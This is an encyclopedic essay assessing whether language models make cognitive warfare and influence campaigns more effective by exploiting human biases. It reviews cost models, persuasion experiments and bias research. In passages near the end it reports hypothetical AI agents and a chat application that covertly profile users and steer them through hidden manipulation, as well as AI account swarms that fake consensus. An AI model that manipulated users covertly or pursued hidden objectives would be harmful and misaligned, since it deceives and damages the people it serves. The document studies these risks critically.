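# AI models and the design of psychological warfare: the risk that known human biases are exploited

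## Cognitive warfare, human biases and what a language model adds

Cognitive warfare is hostile activity meant to change how a population or its leaders perceive, reason and decide. The term appears mostly in military writing of the 2020s, although the practices are much older, and writers still dispute its definition. Interest in it has grown alongside language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and produce text in reply to instructions. Those collections include decades of published research on errors in human judgment. Evidence can only partly settle whether a model can turn that research into an effective campaign against an adversary or a population, because the answer also depends on how one defines a campaign, a bias and manipulation.

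### Origins and definitions

*Definitional ambiguity in cognitive warfare* (Nilsson, Haga and Hellström, 2026) traces the term "cognitive warfare" to a 1996 thesis at the United States Air University about how stress and deception disrupt enemy commanders. The term did not catch on, but the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency revived it in 2017, announcing that the next generation of war would be cognitive. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which prepares the alliance for future conflict, began to work on the idea in 2020.

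In an early and much-cited study from that work, the French officer François du Cluzel (2020) describes cognitive warfare as the use of knowledge for conflict. In his account, it aims to attack how people think rather than what they think, and above all to erode the trust on which institutions and alliances rest. It can be waged without armed forces and has no natural end, since nobody surrenders or signs a peace treaty.

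The command's own definition, in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Cognitive Warfare* (2023), covers activities, coordinated with a state's other instruments of power, that affect attitudes and behaviour "by influencing, protecting, or disrupting" the cognition of individuals, groups or populations to gain an advantage over an adversary. Because it includes "protecting", defending one's own public also counts as cognitive warfare, whereas du Cluzel mostly describes an attack. A newer definition, in a report by NATO's chief scientist that is also titled *Cognitive Warfare* and does not state official policy, is the fight for "cognitive superiority" by military and non-military means, in peace as well as war. The same report also describes cognitive warfare more loosely as the use of all available knowledge and tools to affect behaviour through cognition, which seems broad enough to cover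 almost any public statement by a hostile government.

### Propaganda, psychological operations and information warfare

A psychological operation is a military's planned use of messages to influence the emotions, reasoning and behaviour of a chosen audience. "Influence operation" is a wider term for any organised effort to shape opinion or behaviour. Such an operation is covert when its organisers hide their identity. Information warfare, as du Cluzel uses the phrase, aims to control the flow of information, and its American designers meant it to support fighting on the battlefield.

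Proponents of the term "cognitive warfare" think it covers more than the older terms do. In *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (2025), Tanna Krewson, who designed the concept for NATO, treats psychological and information operations as tools and cognitive warfare as the fight in which states use them. According to the chief scientist's report, a psychological operation has an approved audience and a specific objective, while cognitive warfare may have neither, may use any means, and often aims only to cause general chaos below the threshold of armed conflict.

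Du Cluzel's distinction between what people think and how they think is the most ambitious of these proposals. A leaflet telling soldiers that their generals have fled tries to change what they think. Years of contradictory stories that leave them unable to trust any report would change how they think. Frank Hoffman, in Small Wars Journal's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025), doubts that the distinction is valid or useful. The example shows why, since the stories would change how soldiers think by changing what they think many times over.

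The contrast with propaganda is weaker still. Du Cluzel argues that people once received propaganda passively but now help to produce and spread it, mostly without meaning to. Yet the definition of propaganda he quotes already includes winning people's "active or passive participation". Social media have surely changed the scale of that participation, which may be a reason for alarm but not for a new category.

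### The complaint that nobody can test it

Krewson's opening example is the chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, in August 2013. Russian media, diplomats and networks of fake accounts suggested that the attack was a false flag or that the footage was staged, drawing on the mistrust left by false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. The United States, which had called chemical weapons a red line, backed away from strikes and accepted a Russian-brokered deal. Krewson treats the hesitation as an intended effect of the campaign. The order of events fits that reading but does not show that the campaign caused the hesitation, because the Iraq war had already given the US government reasons to hesitate.

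In Small Wars Journal's *The Black Box Problem in Cognitive Warfare* (2026), Kyuichi Miyazaki, a psychologist at a research institute of Japan's air force, turns this difficulty into a general objection. An analyst can observe the messages that go in and the behaviour that comes out, but has to infer the attention, belief and trust in between. The inference easily becomes circular. The analyst concludes from people's distrust of their government that the campaign must have degraded their trust, then cites the same distrust as proof. Miyazaki therefore wants anyone who uses the term to specify the input, the output, the mental process in question and the evidence that connects them. For Ghouta, the input and output are easy to specify and the mental process is presumably doubt, but Krewson's account contains no evidence connecting them. *Rethinking Cognition in Cognitive Warfare* points out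 that a government that mistakes the mechanism may also pick the wrong countermeasure.

Few writers on the subject have tried to meet such a standard. Nilsson and colleagues, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, reviewed 52 publications that use the term "cognitive warfare". They classed 44 as conceptual, five as mixed and only three as mainly empirical, even though they counted generously. Nineteen of the 52 did not distinguish cognitive warfare from other kinds of warfare. The claim that cognitive warfare is new is also weak, because Paul Linebarger described psychological warfare in the 1940s as the application of psychology to the conduct of war. Nilsson and colleagues accept that a vague term can be useful inside a bureaucracy, where it attracts attention and money. The US Congress seems to have noticed the problem, since its defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to define cognitive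 warfare.

*Defining Cognitive Warfare*, another review of the literature, favours a broad definition based on the intended effect, without specifying a method, because a definition tied to today's techniques would go out of date when new ones appear. That is a reasonable concern for someone drafting a law, but leaving out the method makes matters worse for a researcher, because the definition then doesn't indicate what to measure.

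The objection weakens the large claims more than the small ones. Nobody can rerun the Ghouta debate without the false stories, but researchers can show one group of people a message, show another group something else, and compare what the two groups believe afterwards. Researchers can get this kind of evidence for AI systems, though it bears only indirectly on wars.

### Cognitive biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning. Confirmation bias, for example, is the tendency to seek and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. A buyer who already likes a used car reads the good reviews closely and skims the complaints. Because the direction of these errors is predictable, other people can in principle exploit them.

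Du Cluzel calls confirmation bias probably the most common and most damaging bias. He adds that people tend to believe statements they have heard before, and that when flooded with information they take shortcuts in deciding whom to trust. These tendencies vary in strength between people and situations, though he writes as if they were fixed properties of the brain. Knowing that a bias exists is also not enough to know how to influence a particular population with it, and the military literature often doesn't address this gap. Nilsson and colleagues used ChatGPT to group the publications they reviewed, then checked the grouping by hand. About 65% of the publications describe exploiting biases, emotions and attention as a method of cognitive warfare. The reviewers complain that most of the writers who borrow these ideas from psychology do not engage with the research behind them.

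### Rational persuasion and manipulation

Much influence exploits no bias, so a test of AI systems needs to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable ways of changing someone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the distinction that Google DeepMind uses in its experiments on AI persuaders. The distinction comes from a 2024 framework by El-Sayed and colleagues.

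Persuasion, in this framework, is any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject, and the persuader is open about the goal. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A financial adviser who explains the fees and risks of two funds is persuading rationally, but one who falsely claims that the offer ends tonight, so that the customer signs before thinking it over, is manipulating the customer.

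It is also deception, which Akbulut and colleagues define as deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief and treat as a special case of manipulation. They don't count coercion as manipulation, because it forcibly restricts a person's choices, as when an employer tells staff to sign or leave. They also exclude nudging, which changes how options are arranged, as when a company enrols its staff in a pension scheme unless they opt out. But nudging is hard to separate from manipulation, because automatic enrolment works partly through a well-known bias: people tend to stay with whatever they already have. The difference between a fair nudge and manipulation may be whether the person can easily see the arrangement and choose otherwise.

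Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's capacity to deliberate. By their definition, every act of manipulation involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or behaviour damages the person's own interests. A doctor who exaggerates a danger to get a patient vaccinated does process harm but quite possibly no outcome harm. The distinction matters legally because the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative practices only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

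Each kind of harm has its own measure. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative cues under given instructions. A cue is an identifiable tactic in a message, such as an appeal to fear or false urgency, and researchers can count cues without settling whether the model intends anything. Efficacy is how much the model's messages change what people believe or do, relative to a comparison group. Someone who changes their mind after talking to a model may have responded to its facts rather than to manipulative cues, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

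None of this matches the military terms exactly. A covert influence operation could consist entirely of true statements and sound arguments and still fall short of rational persuasion, because the audience does not know who is speaking or why. Krewson makes the related point that accurate content can mislead people about how many others agree with it if someone frames it emotionally and amplifies it enough.

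### The stages of a campaign

Any influence campaign, commercial or military, involves studying an audience, choosing a message, distributing it and measuring the response. *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) describes an attacker's capabilities in similar terms: access to the audience, crafting content, amplification, and adapting to what the defender does. A language model could help at every stage, but more at some than at others. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can achieve with a model than without one.

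Du Cluzel considers studying the audience more important than anything that comes later. A model can summarise what people in a community have written, or what published research has found about people like them. But the summary is only as good as the material, and an attacker who already knows the audience well may learn little from it.

A language model's most obvious contribution is to writing. It can draft a message, translate it and produce versions for different readers at very little cost. Miyazaki accepts that AI may make content cheaper to produce and personalise, but does not think this creates a new kind of effect on the mind. Cheap text can still be ineffective, and the only way to find out is to measure its efficacy.

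Distribution depends less on text and requires accounts, money, access to platforms and, ideally, speakers the audience already trusts. A model can write posts and replies, and one connected to other software can do some of the routine work, but neither ability guarantees anyone's attention.

At the last stage a model can sort thousands of responses by topic and tone, but responses are a poor guide to effect. Rushing and colleagues point out that reach and engagement do not show whether anyone's judgment has changed, and propose measuring how long an adversary takes to decide and how often the decision is wrong. Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer, considers such measures better than counting likes but unworkable in war. In Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* he argues that too many other things slow a commander down, and that nobody can observe the decision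 the commander would have made otherwise. Even large companies, he notes, cannot tell precisely what their advertising achieves. Sorting responses faster does not show what would have happened without the operation, so an attacker who relies on a model here may only get quicker feedback that does not measure the operation's effect.

### Dual use

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Research on biases is unusually dual-use, because a description of how people make mistakes is useful to anyone who deals with people.

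The clearest legitimate use of knowledge about biases is teaching. Du Cluzel wants officers to learn about biases primarily to recognise their own, since a staff that looks only for confirming evidence can miss a threat or accidentally escalate a crisis. Advertisers have long studied attention and choice, and they can legitimately use the results to make an honest offer easier to notice and understand. The knowledge also helps with defence, because a government that wants to warn its public about a hostile campaign needs to understand which weakness the campaign exploits.

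Methods developed for commercial advertising can easily be turned to psychological warfare. Du Cluzel's example is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that combined personal data with machine learning to profile voters and target them with political advertisements. He treats the case as proof that commercial methods can serve as weapons, though he doesn't measure whether the advertisements changed any votes. NATO's chief scientist recommends studying cognition both to improve the alliance's own judgment and to "predict, manipulate and make sense of adversary behaviour". In his foreword, he writes of a need to conduct cognitive warfare as well as defend against it, but the report that follows describes its research as purely defensive.

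A teacher, an advertiser and a propagandist can all ask a language model to explain confirmation bias, and the same accurate answer is useful to all three. A developer who removed the subject from the model would take it away from the teacher too. The three differ in what they intend to do and to whom, but they don't have to mention either when they ask.

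## The argument that models make such campaigns easier, and the case against it

A propagandist with an accurate explanation of confirmation bias is still a long way from a campaign. The argument that a language model covers the remaining distance has four premises:

1. Models can reproduce what researchers have published about human biases.
2. They can match a bias to a particular audience.
3. They can do this cheaply for many audiences.
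4. The resulting messages change what people decide.

The argument depends on all four conditions, since a model that met only the first three would produce a lot of well-informed text with no effect. Even if a model met all four, that would not show that it made a difference. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), an early statement of the worry, concedes that influence operations "do not need AI models in order to succeed", so a campaign that succeeded with a model might have succeeded without one.

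### Biases and the people who have them

The first premise is the easiest to accept, because textbooks cover the main biases. The obvious objection is that a propagandist could read the textbook, so the model adds nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a group of experts, answers a similar objection about biological weapons by noting that the relevant information is already online, but a model lets a novice find it and put it in context faster than a search engine does. The same presumably holds for psychology, though novices should gain less, because a chapter on biases is easier to follow than a virology protocol, and experienced propagandists may gain nothing.

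A more serious problem is that published research on persuasion is a poor guide to what will work. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, gave a chatbot guidance drawn from research on persuasive conversation. The chatbot moved opinions on immigration about as far as a video of a teacher telling his own story. In a second experiment, with a newer model and three political issues, it did no better than ordinary campaign advertisements. These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may persuade better. But Chen and colleagues also cite research in which political professionals were bad at predicting which messages would persuade the public, so a model that draws on the published studies probably can't predict this reliably either.

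One bias can work in opposite directions on two audiences, which is a problem for the second premise. An example is the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe statements more when they are repeated. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* raises the possibility that models will make this effect easier to exploit, because they can reword a claim each time, whereas earlier campaigns pasted identical text from many accounts. However, *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of AI's role in the 2024 elections, cites a study in which repeating Donald Trump's false statements made Republicans believe them more and Democrats believe them less. It also reports that the effect disappears when people distrust the source.

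To match the bias to the audience, an attacker has to know how that audience regards the speaker, which isn't in any textbook. A model might infer it from what people post. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect AI agents to do this community by community. Simon and Altay have found the results of AI-driven targeting unimpressive so far.

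### The price of a post

The third premise is the easiest to quantify. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) models what a propagandist spends on writing. A writer who earns w an hour and produces L posts an hour costs w/L per post. Press reports on Russian operations suggest wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and an output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. From these ranges, Musser calculates an average of about 44 cents a post.

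With a language model, the same person reviews drafts instead of writing them. Let α be how many times faster reviewing is than writing, IC the cost of generating one draft, and p the share of drafts that are usable. The model saves money when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

If a post costs 44 cents to write by hand and reviewing is four times as fast as writing, reviewing a draft costs 11 cents. With a model that generates drafts for one cent each, half of them usable, a post costs (11 + 1) / 0.5 = 24 cents. If only a quarter of the drafts are usable, the cost rises to 48 cents, more than writing by hand. Musser tries review speeds from 2 to 10 times the writing speed and finds that a model starts to save money when roughly 25% of its drafts are usable, while a highly reliable one can cut writing costs by up to 70%. The generation prices date from 2023, but they hardly affect the result because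 wages make up most of the cost. Models have improved considerably since then, so savings near 70% are now easier to believe.

So the third premise holds for text. It also fits the evidence from a Russian-linked news site. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) found that the site's output rose 2.4 times after its operators adopted a model, without becoming less persuasive.

Musser points out, though, that writing is only part of the expense, and that some operations spend more on maintaining fake accounts or finding channels. The Russian operation around the 2016 US election may be an example. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people at the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, published almost 1,000 pieces a week at their peak. That is two or three pieces per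 person per week, while one employer in the same industry expected 200 comments per shift. Either the count misses most of the output, or the staff spent most of their time on something other than writing, in which case cheap text would have saved the agency little.

### Uplift as a comparison

Measuring uplift requires a comparison with people who work without a model, and biologists have the most practice at it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, some with language models and the internet, the others with the internet alone. The researchers blocked every known AI tool for the second group, including the AI summaries in search engines. The study therefore compared people who had a model with people who could still look things up, which is also the fair comparison for propagandists.

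*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds that the idea of uplift is not well defined until the researcher specifies an attacker, with motives and resources. It also recommends measuring success at several points along the way instead of only at the end. That advice suits propaganda well, because nobody is going to let two teams run hostile campaigns against a real population to see which does better. Researchers can, however, estimate the parts of a campaign's effect separately:

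total effect = people reached × share who pay attention × average change per person × share of the change that lasts

Uplift is this product with the model minus the product without it. Because the factors are multiplied, a tenfold improvement in one adds little if another is close to zero. The number of posts is not one of the factors, so more posts help only if they reach more people, hold more attention, or change more minds.

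In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college fees rose by about 13 percentage points straight after the conversation or the video, and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. About two fifths of the change lasted, for both the chatbot and the human. Because participants in a paid survey have to pay attention, the researchers also advertised the chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages. At the same rates, a campaign that reached 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 changed votes.

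Chen and colleagues then estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. These estimates favour the chatbot because they assume that all of its experimental effect survives in the real world, but only 1% of the advertisement's. The 1% figure was the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and still conclude that chatbots are not yet a substantially greater threat than existing methods, though their figures would support a stronger version of that conclusion.

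A model can probably help a campaign most with the last two parts of the formula, and it can help least with reach. It can answer a person's particular doubts and continue the conversation a week later, whereas an advertisement can only be repeated. Chen and colleagues studied the effect of a single conversation, but they expect that people who come to trust a chatbot over time will be easier to persuade.

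### Attention and trust

Simon and Altay describe attention as "the main bottleneck". To have an effect, false content has to exist, reach people and persuade them, and AI clearly helps only with the first step. People have limited time, political messages compete with entertainment, and most people rely on a few news sources they already know. The internet contains plenty of misinformation that almost nobody reads, and most of those who do read it went looking for it. More misinformation therefore changes little unless there is unmet demand for it.

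Trust is even scarcer, and a model can't supply it. *Don't Panic (Yet)* gives the example of a poor-quality phone video shared by the BBC, which has far more impact than a flawless one shared by an ordinary account because viewers rely on the BBC to check it. A model can improve the video but not the reputation of the account that shares it. Russia's 2016 operation had the same difficulty. On Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

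Schroeder and colleagues cite the same figures to support the opposite conclusion. They think human staffing limited the operation and that AI can remove this limit. They describe a malicious AI swarm, a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other, adapt to people's responses and need little supervision. Such agents could join a community, stay for months and gain followers. By agreeing with each other, they could also make an opinion look more common than it is, which exploits people's tendency to take cues from their peers. If this works, the model provides distribution as well as text, and the bottleneck objection becomes much weaker.

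It is still unclear whether such campaigns work. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional on how platforms behave, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, reports that the components exist but that nobody has yet proved wide deployment of fully autonomous swarms. A thousand fake accounts agreeing with each other in a forum with no real users also reach nobody, unless the platform's ranking system treats their activity as popularity and shows it to real people. This objection seems sound against an attacker who only posts more, but much weaker against one who can hold conversations where people already talk.

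### Audiences that resist

For elections, the evidence against the fourth premise is strong. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans voted for in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, and the advertisements had minimal effect. People are also fairly good at recognising false news, and their more common mistake is to disbelieve true news.

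But the choice of a president is about the hardest thing to influence, since voters have long-standing loyalties and constantly hear from both sides. People have no such loyalties when they hear a rumour about whether the tap water is safe after a flood. Simon and Altay allow that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate, and they limit their argument to democracies.

Some campaigns don't need anyone to believe them, either. Du Cluzel's attacker wants to erode trust, and a public that doubts true news has already lost some of it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because the discovery of fake accounts makes people suspicious of real ones. Scepticism would then protect people from a false story but still help the attacker. However, this reply moves the argument from votes and stated beliefs, which researchers can measure,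 to a general loss of trust, which has many other causes. Miyazaki's complaint about circular inference applies here.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the expert review found measurable changes of belief in experiments, but little evidence so far that AI content manipulates people at scale.

### What each attacker lacks

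How much a model adds depends on what the attacker already has. A state service has money, accounts, trained staff and some knowledge of its target. It lacks labour, particularly people who write fluently in the target's language, and a model can provide this. Musser finds that even a state with many large operations a year is unlikely to save money by training a model for the purpose. It can instead use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and run it privately, out of any developer's sight. A developer who monitors customers therefore adds little to propagandists' costs as long as a comparable open model exists.

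A contractor that sells campaigns is in a similar position but has to make a profit. Cheaper writing lets it keep a larger margin or lower its price, and a lower price could bring in clients who previously could not afford a campaign. These might include domestic politicians and parties, which Schroeder and colleagues describe as increasingly important drivers of online manipulation. The contractor usually can't prove that its campaigns work, and a model doesn't change that, though a longer report full of posts may well satisfy a client who has no way of checking.

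A small group with little expertise lacks most of what a campaign needs, including psychological knowledge, languages, staff, accounts and a following. A model supplies the knowledge and languages, and can do some of the work of staff. The group's messages may improve more than anyone else's and still reach almost nobody. The Safety Report describes an unresolved debate, in biology and chemistry, about whether AI mainly helps novices or makes experts more efficient. In propaganda, experts have the advantage because they already have an audience, and the effect of any improvement in a message is multiplied by the number of people it reaches. A small group could be an exception if other people chose to spread its message.

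The price of text is irrelevant when an operation targets only a few decision-makers, such as a minister and six advisers, because the attacker can spend months on each person. The attacker needs private knowledge of these people and a channel they trust, and both are scarce. A model can summarise what the minister has said in public, but the minister also has officials, colleagues and intelligence briefings to consult. Experiments help little in judging the danger, because an average shift of five points among thousands of strangers doesn't indicate what one well-advised person will do. This kind of operation has the least evidence, although a single changed decision could matter more than a large shift in public opinion.

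The last pathway avoids the distribution problem. *Accelerated Cognitive Warfare via the Dual Use of Large Language Models* (2023), a short concept paper, describes a hypothetical chat application that provides a legitimate, profitable service while building a psychological profile of each user from their conversations. When a profile identifies a user as a promising target, the application begins adding manipulation to its ordinary answers, gradually enough that the user does not notice, until the user does something that harms the public and benefits the operator. The paper suggests that success could produce more mass shootings or more leakers like Edward Snowden.

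The paper falls far short of showing that an application could covertly manipulate its users. It argues that figures from app marketplaces can confirm the early steps, in which the application attracts users, and that the success of cognitive behavioural therapy indirectly confirms the final ones. But a patient in therapy knows what the therapist is trying to change and wants to change it, so therapy's success is weak evidence for covert influence on people who would object. The paper leaves open how to carry out the middle steps, which are to profile someone accurately from untidy conversation, keep the manipulation unnoticed, and turn trust in one kind of help into trust in another. The prototype it describes only profiles employees, and only on whether they follow security rules.

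More recent work gives some support to one of the missing steps. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. Steering someone towards a bad financial choice in an experiment is still very far from steering them towards a mass shooting. The more believable version of this pathway is a popular application that slightly shifts many users' views on one political question. An attacker would have difficulty getting control of such an application, unless it were a company or government that already had one. If the manipulation were discovered, the operator could lose the entire business.

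### Defenders with the same tools

Governments, platforms and journalists can also use language models to monitor posts, translate them and draft replies. Schroeder and colleagues give two reasons why this does not cancel the attacker's advantage: platforms tend to reward outrage and fear over calm correction, and honest defenders cannot impersonate or deceive people. The first depends on how platforms rank posts, which they could change. The second is harder to change, but honesty also helps defenders keep people's trust, which is the hardest thing for an attacker to get, according to Simon and Altay.

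Rushing and colleagues analyse such a contest by describing both attacker and defender in terms of their objectives, capabilities and costs. They judge the result by how well each side gets through the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that the US Air Force colonel John Boyd proposed as a description of combat. Acute effects on this loop last minutes to days, while chronic effects build up over weeks to years and change the conditions under which the next crisis begins. For instance, a population that has slowly lost faith in its officials will take longer to accept their correction in a crisis.

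Rushing and colleagues work through an example set in Norland, a fictional country negotiating a basing agreement with an allied task force. After an ambiguous logistics accident, the defenders have 72 hours to decide whether to stop their convoys, impose curfews, name a culprit and continue with the agreement. The attacker floods the country with conflicting stories, and switches from "it happened" to "they are covering it up" when the corrections arrive. The defenders argue over the facts, wait for legal clearance and pause at least one operation unnecessarily. Rushing and colleagues judge that the attacker wins.

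They also acknowledge that the case contains no real data. Its starting conditions determine the result. The defender has fragmented reporting, uneven training and slow approvals, while the attacker has prepared accounts and a supply of stories that are easy to produce. Different assumptions would have produced a different winner, so the example is not evidence that attackers generally win.

Its comparison of the work each side must do is more useful. The attacker can invent another version of a story with almost no effort, while the defender has to establish what happened, clear a statement with lawyers and agree on it with several ministries. A language model directly reduces the effort of the attacker's main task. It also speeds up the defender's monitoring and drafting, but a minister still has to approve the statement, and somebody still has to find out what happened to the convoy. Rushing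 and colleagues recommend mostly organisational remedies: rehearsed fact-checking procedures, pre-approved statements and faster coordination between agencies. These would help just as much against a campaign written by people.

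## How reliably known biases change decisions: the psychology experiments

Long before language models existed, psychologists were measuring how much a change of wording, an irrelevant number or a repeated claim shifts people's judgments. Their results help test the premise that a model's messages change what people decide. If a bias barely affects anyone, better writing alone will not make it useful in psychological warfare.

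Researchers usually report the strength of a bias as an effect size, d (or g, a close variant). It is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread within a group. At d = 0.4, a randomly chosen person from the treated group scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect. At d = 1, the figure is 76%.

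### Framing and the disease problem

A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because someone has described the same options in another way. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, demonstrated it with short questionnaires that students filled in during class. The students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes:

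- Programme A saves 200 people for certain.
- Programme B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

72% chose A. A different group of 155 read the same story with these options:

- Under programme C, 400 people die for certain.
- Programme D has a 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 die.

This time 78% chose the gamble, D, so the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% to 22%. But A and C are the same programme, because if 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die. B and D are also the same as each other, and the expected number of deaths is 400 under all four. A person can reasonably prefer either certainty or the gamble, but has no reason to switch when the description counts deaths instead of survivors.

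Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life counts for less than the one before. As an illustration, if saving n people feels worth √n, programme A is worth √200, or about 14.1, and B is worth 1/3 × √600, or about 8.2, so people choose the certain option. If n deaths feel like −√n, programme C is worth −20 and D is worth 2/3 × −√600, or about −16.3, so they choose the gamble. The full theory also allows for people misjudging the probabilities.

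A less famous result in the same article matters as much to anyone hoping to exploit framing. Faced with two separate money problems, 73% of respondents picked a pair of options that together gave a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another available pair gave a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better in every respect. When Tversky and Kahneman added up the options beforehand, all 86 respondents in a new group chose the better pair. The mistake depended on people seeing the options separately, and in a public argument an opponent can combine them.

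### Anchoring and loss aversion

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff et al., 2014), better known as Many Labs, tested anchoring and other effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Participants told that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants guessed about 1 million on average, while those told it had fewer than 5 million guessed about 3 million. Across four such questions, the effect size d ranged from 1.17 to 2.42, which is very large for psychology.

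Most participants presumably had little idea of Chicago's population. Klein and colleagues suggest that differences in local knowledge may explain why the effect varied between samples. An anchor should therefore matter most when the audience cannot check the quantity, as with casualties in a distant battle. Even then, the anchor changes an estimate, and misjudging Chicago's population by a million does not necessarily change what someone does.

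Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Researchers express it as a coefficient, λ. With λ = 2, losing $100 hurts as much as winning $200 pleases, so a person refuses a coin toss to win $150 or lose $100. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955. Smaller reviews give lower figures. Healthcare Economist (2024) lists 1.31 for studies of financial lotteries and 1.49 to 1.73 for studies of how consumers choose brands.

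Such a coefficient describes how a person trades losses against gains. Writers on persuasion sometimes treat it as the strength of a message, but a coefficient of 2 does not make a warning twice as persuasive as a promise. Loss aversion also isn't needed to explain the choice of the gamble in the disease problem. Doubling both losses in the calculation above gives −40 for the certain loss and about −32.7 for the gamble, so the gamble is still preferred.

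### Defaults and conformity

A default is the option that applies if a person does nothing. In *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) count the default effect among the most robust in this literature, but it still varies a great deal. One experiment with 11 pools of participants found a significant effect in ten of them, with effect sizes (d) between about 0.2 and 0.9. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, 17% of default studies found no effect and 3.5% found the opposite of the intended effect. For instance, people who were mailed a prescheduled colonoscopy appointment were less likely to attend than people who had to make their own.

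To exploit people's tendency to keep the default option, an actor has to control the form, website or law that sets it. Governments, employers and platforms often have that control. A foreign intelligence service that can only send messages usually lacks it, so it mostly can't exploit one of the strongest known biases.

Conformity is easier to exploit from outside. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after a group of actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the group in about a third of such trials. A message can try to exploit this tendency by telling people what most others do. Szaszi and colleagues cite British tax authority reminder letters that said nine out of ten people pay on time and brought in millions of pounds. They add that such messages fail in other populations and settings. *A systematic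 review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers health behaviour, found too many positive results among its least precise studies, a common sign that unsuccessful studies are missing.

The tax letter also had the advantage over a covert campaign of coming from an authority that readers recognised and that could fine them. A network of fake accounts has to invent a majority and convince people that it is real.

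### Repetition

Many experiments have tested the illusory truth effect, the tendency to judge repeated statements as truer than new ones. In a typical experiment, participants first see statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, then rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found an effect of g = 0.37 after correcting for the inflated results of small studies.

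Repeating a statement raises its truth rating only modestly. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, followed several hundred people and found an average truth rating of 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones. The effect appeared whether the gap between sessions was a few minutes or a month. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions.

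One result in Ye and colleagues gives some support to the worry that models will strengthen this effect by rewording a claim each time. Statements reworded without changing their meaning produced a larger effect than exact copies did (0.63 against 0.36). However, the difference was not statistically significant, and only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from reworded statements. Rewording does not seem to destroy the effect, so an attacker could use it to avoid detection.

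Other results suggest that repetition would help a propagandist less. The effect was only 0.17 for news headlines. When participants judged whether a statement was true the first time they saw it, the effect fell to 0.10 and might have been zero. When experimenters indicated at the outset that a statement was false, repeating it made people believe it slightly less on average. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) also reports no effect for advertising claims when people concentrated on accuracy. Repetition seems to work mainly on people who aren't considering whether a claim is true, which is common when they scroll through social media but less so when they decide how to vote.

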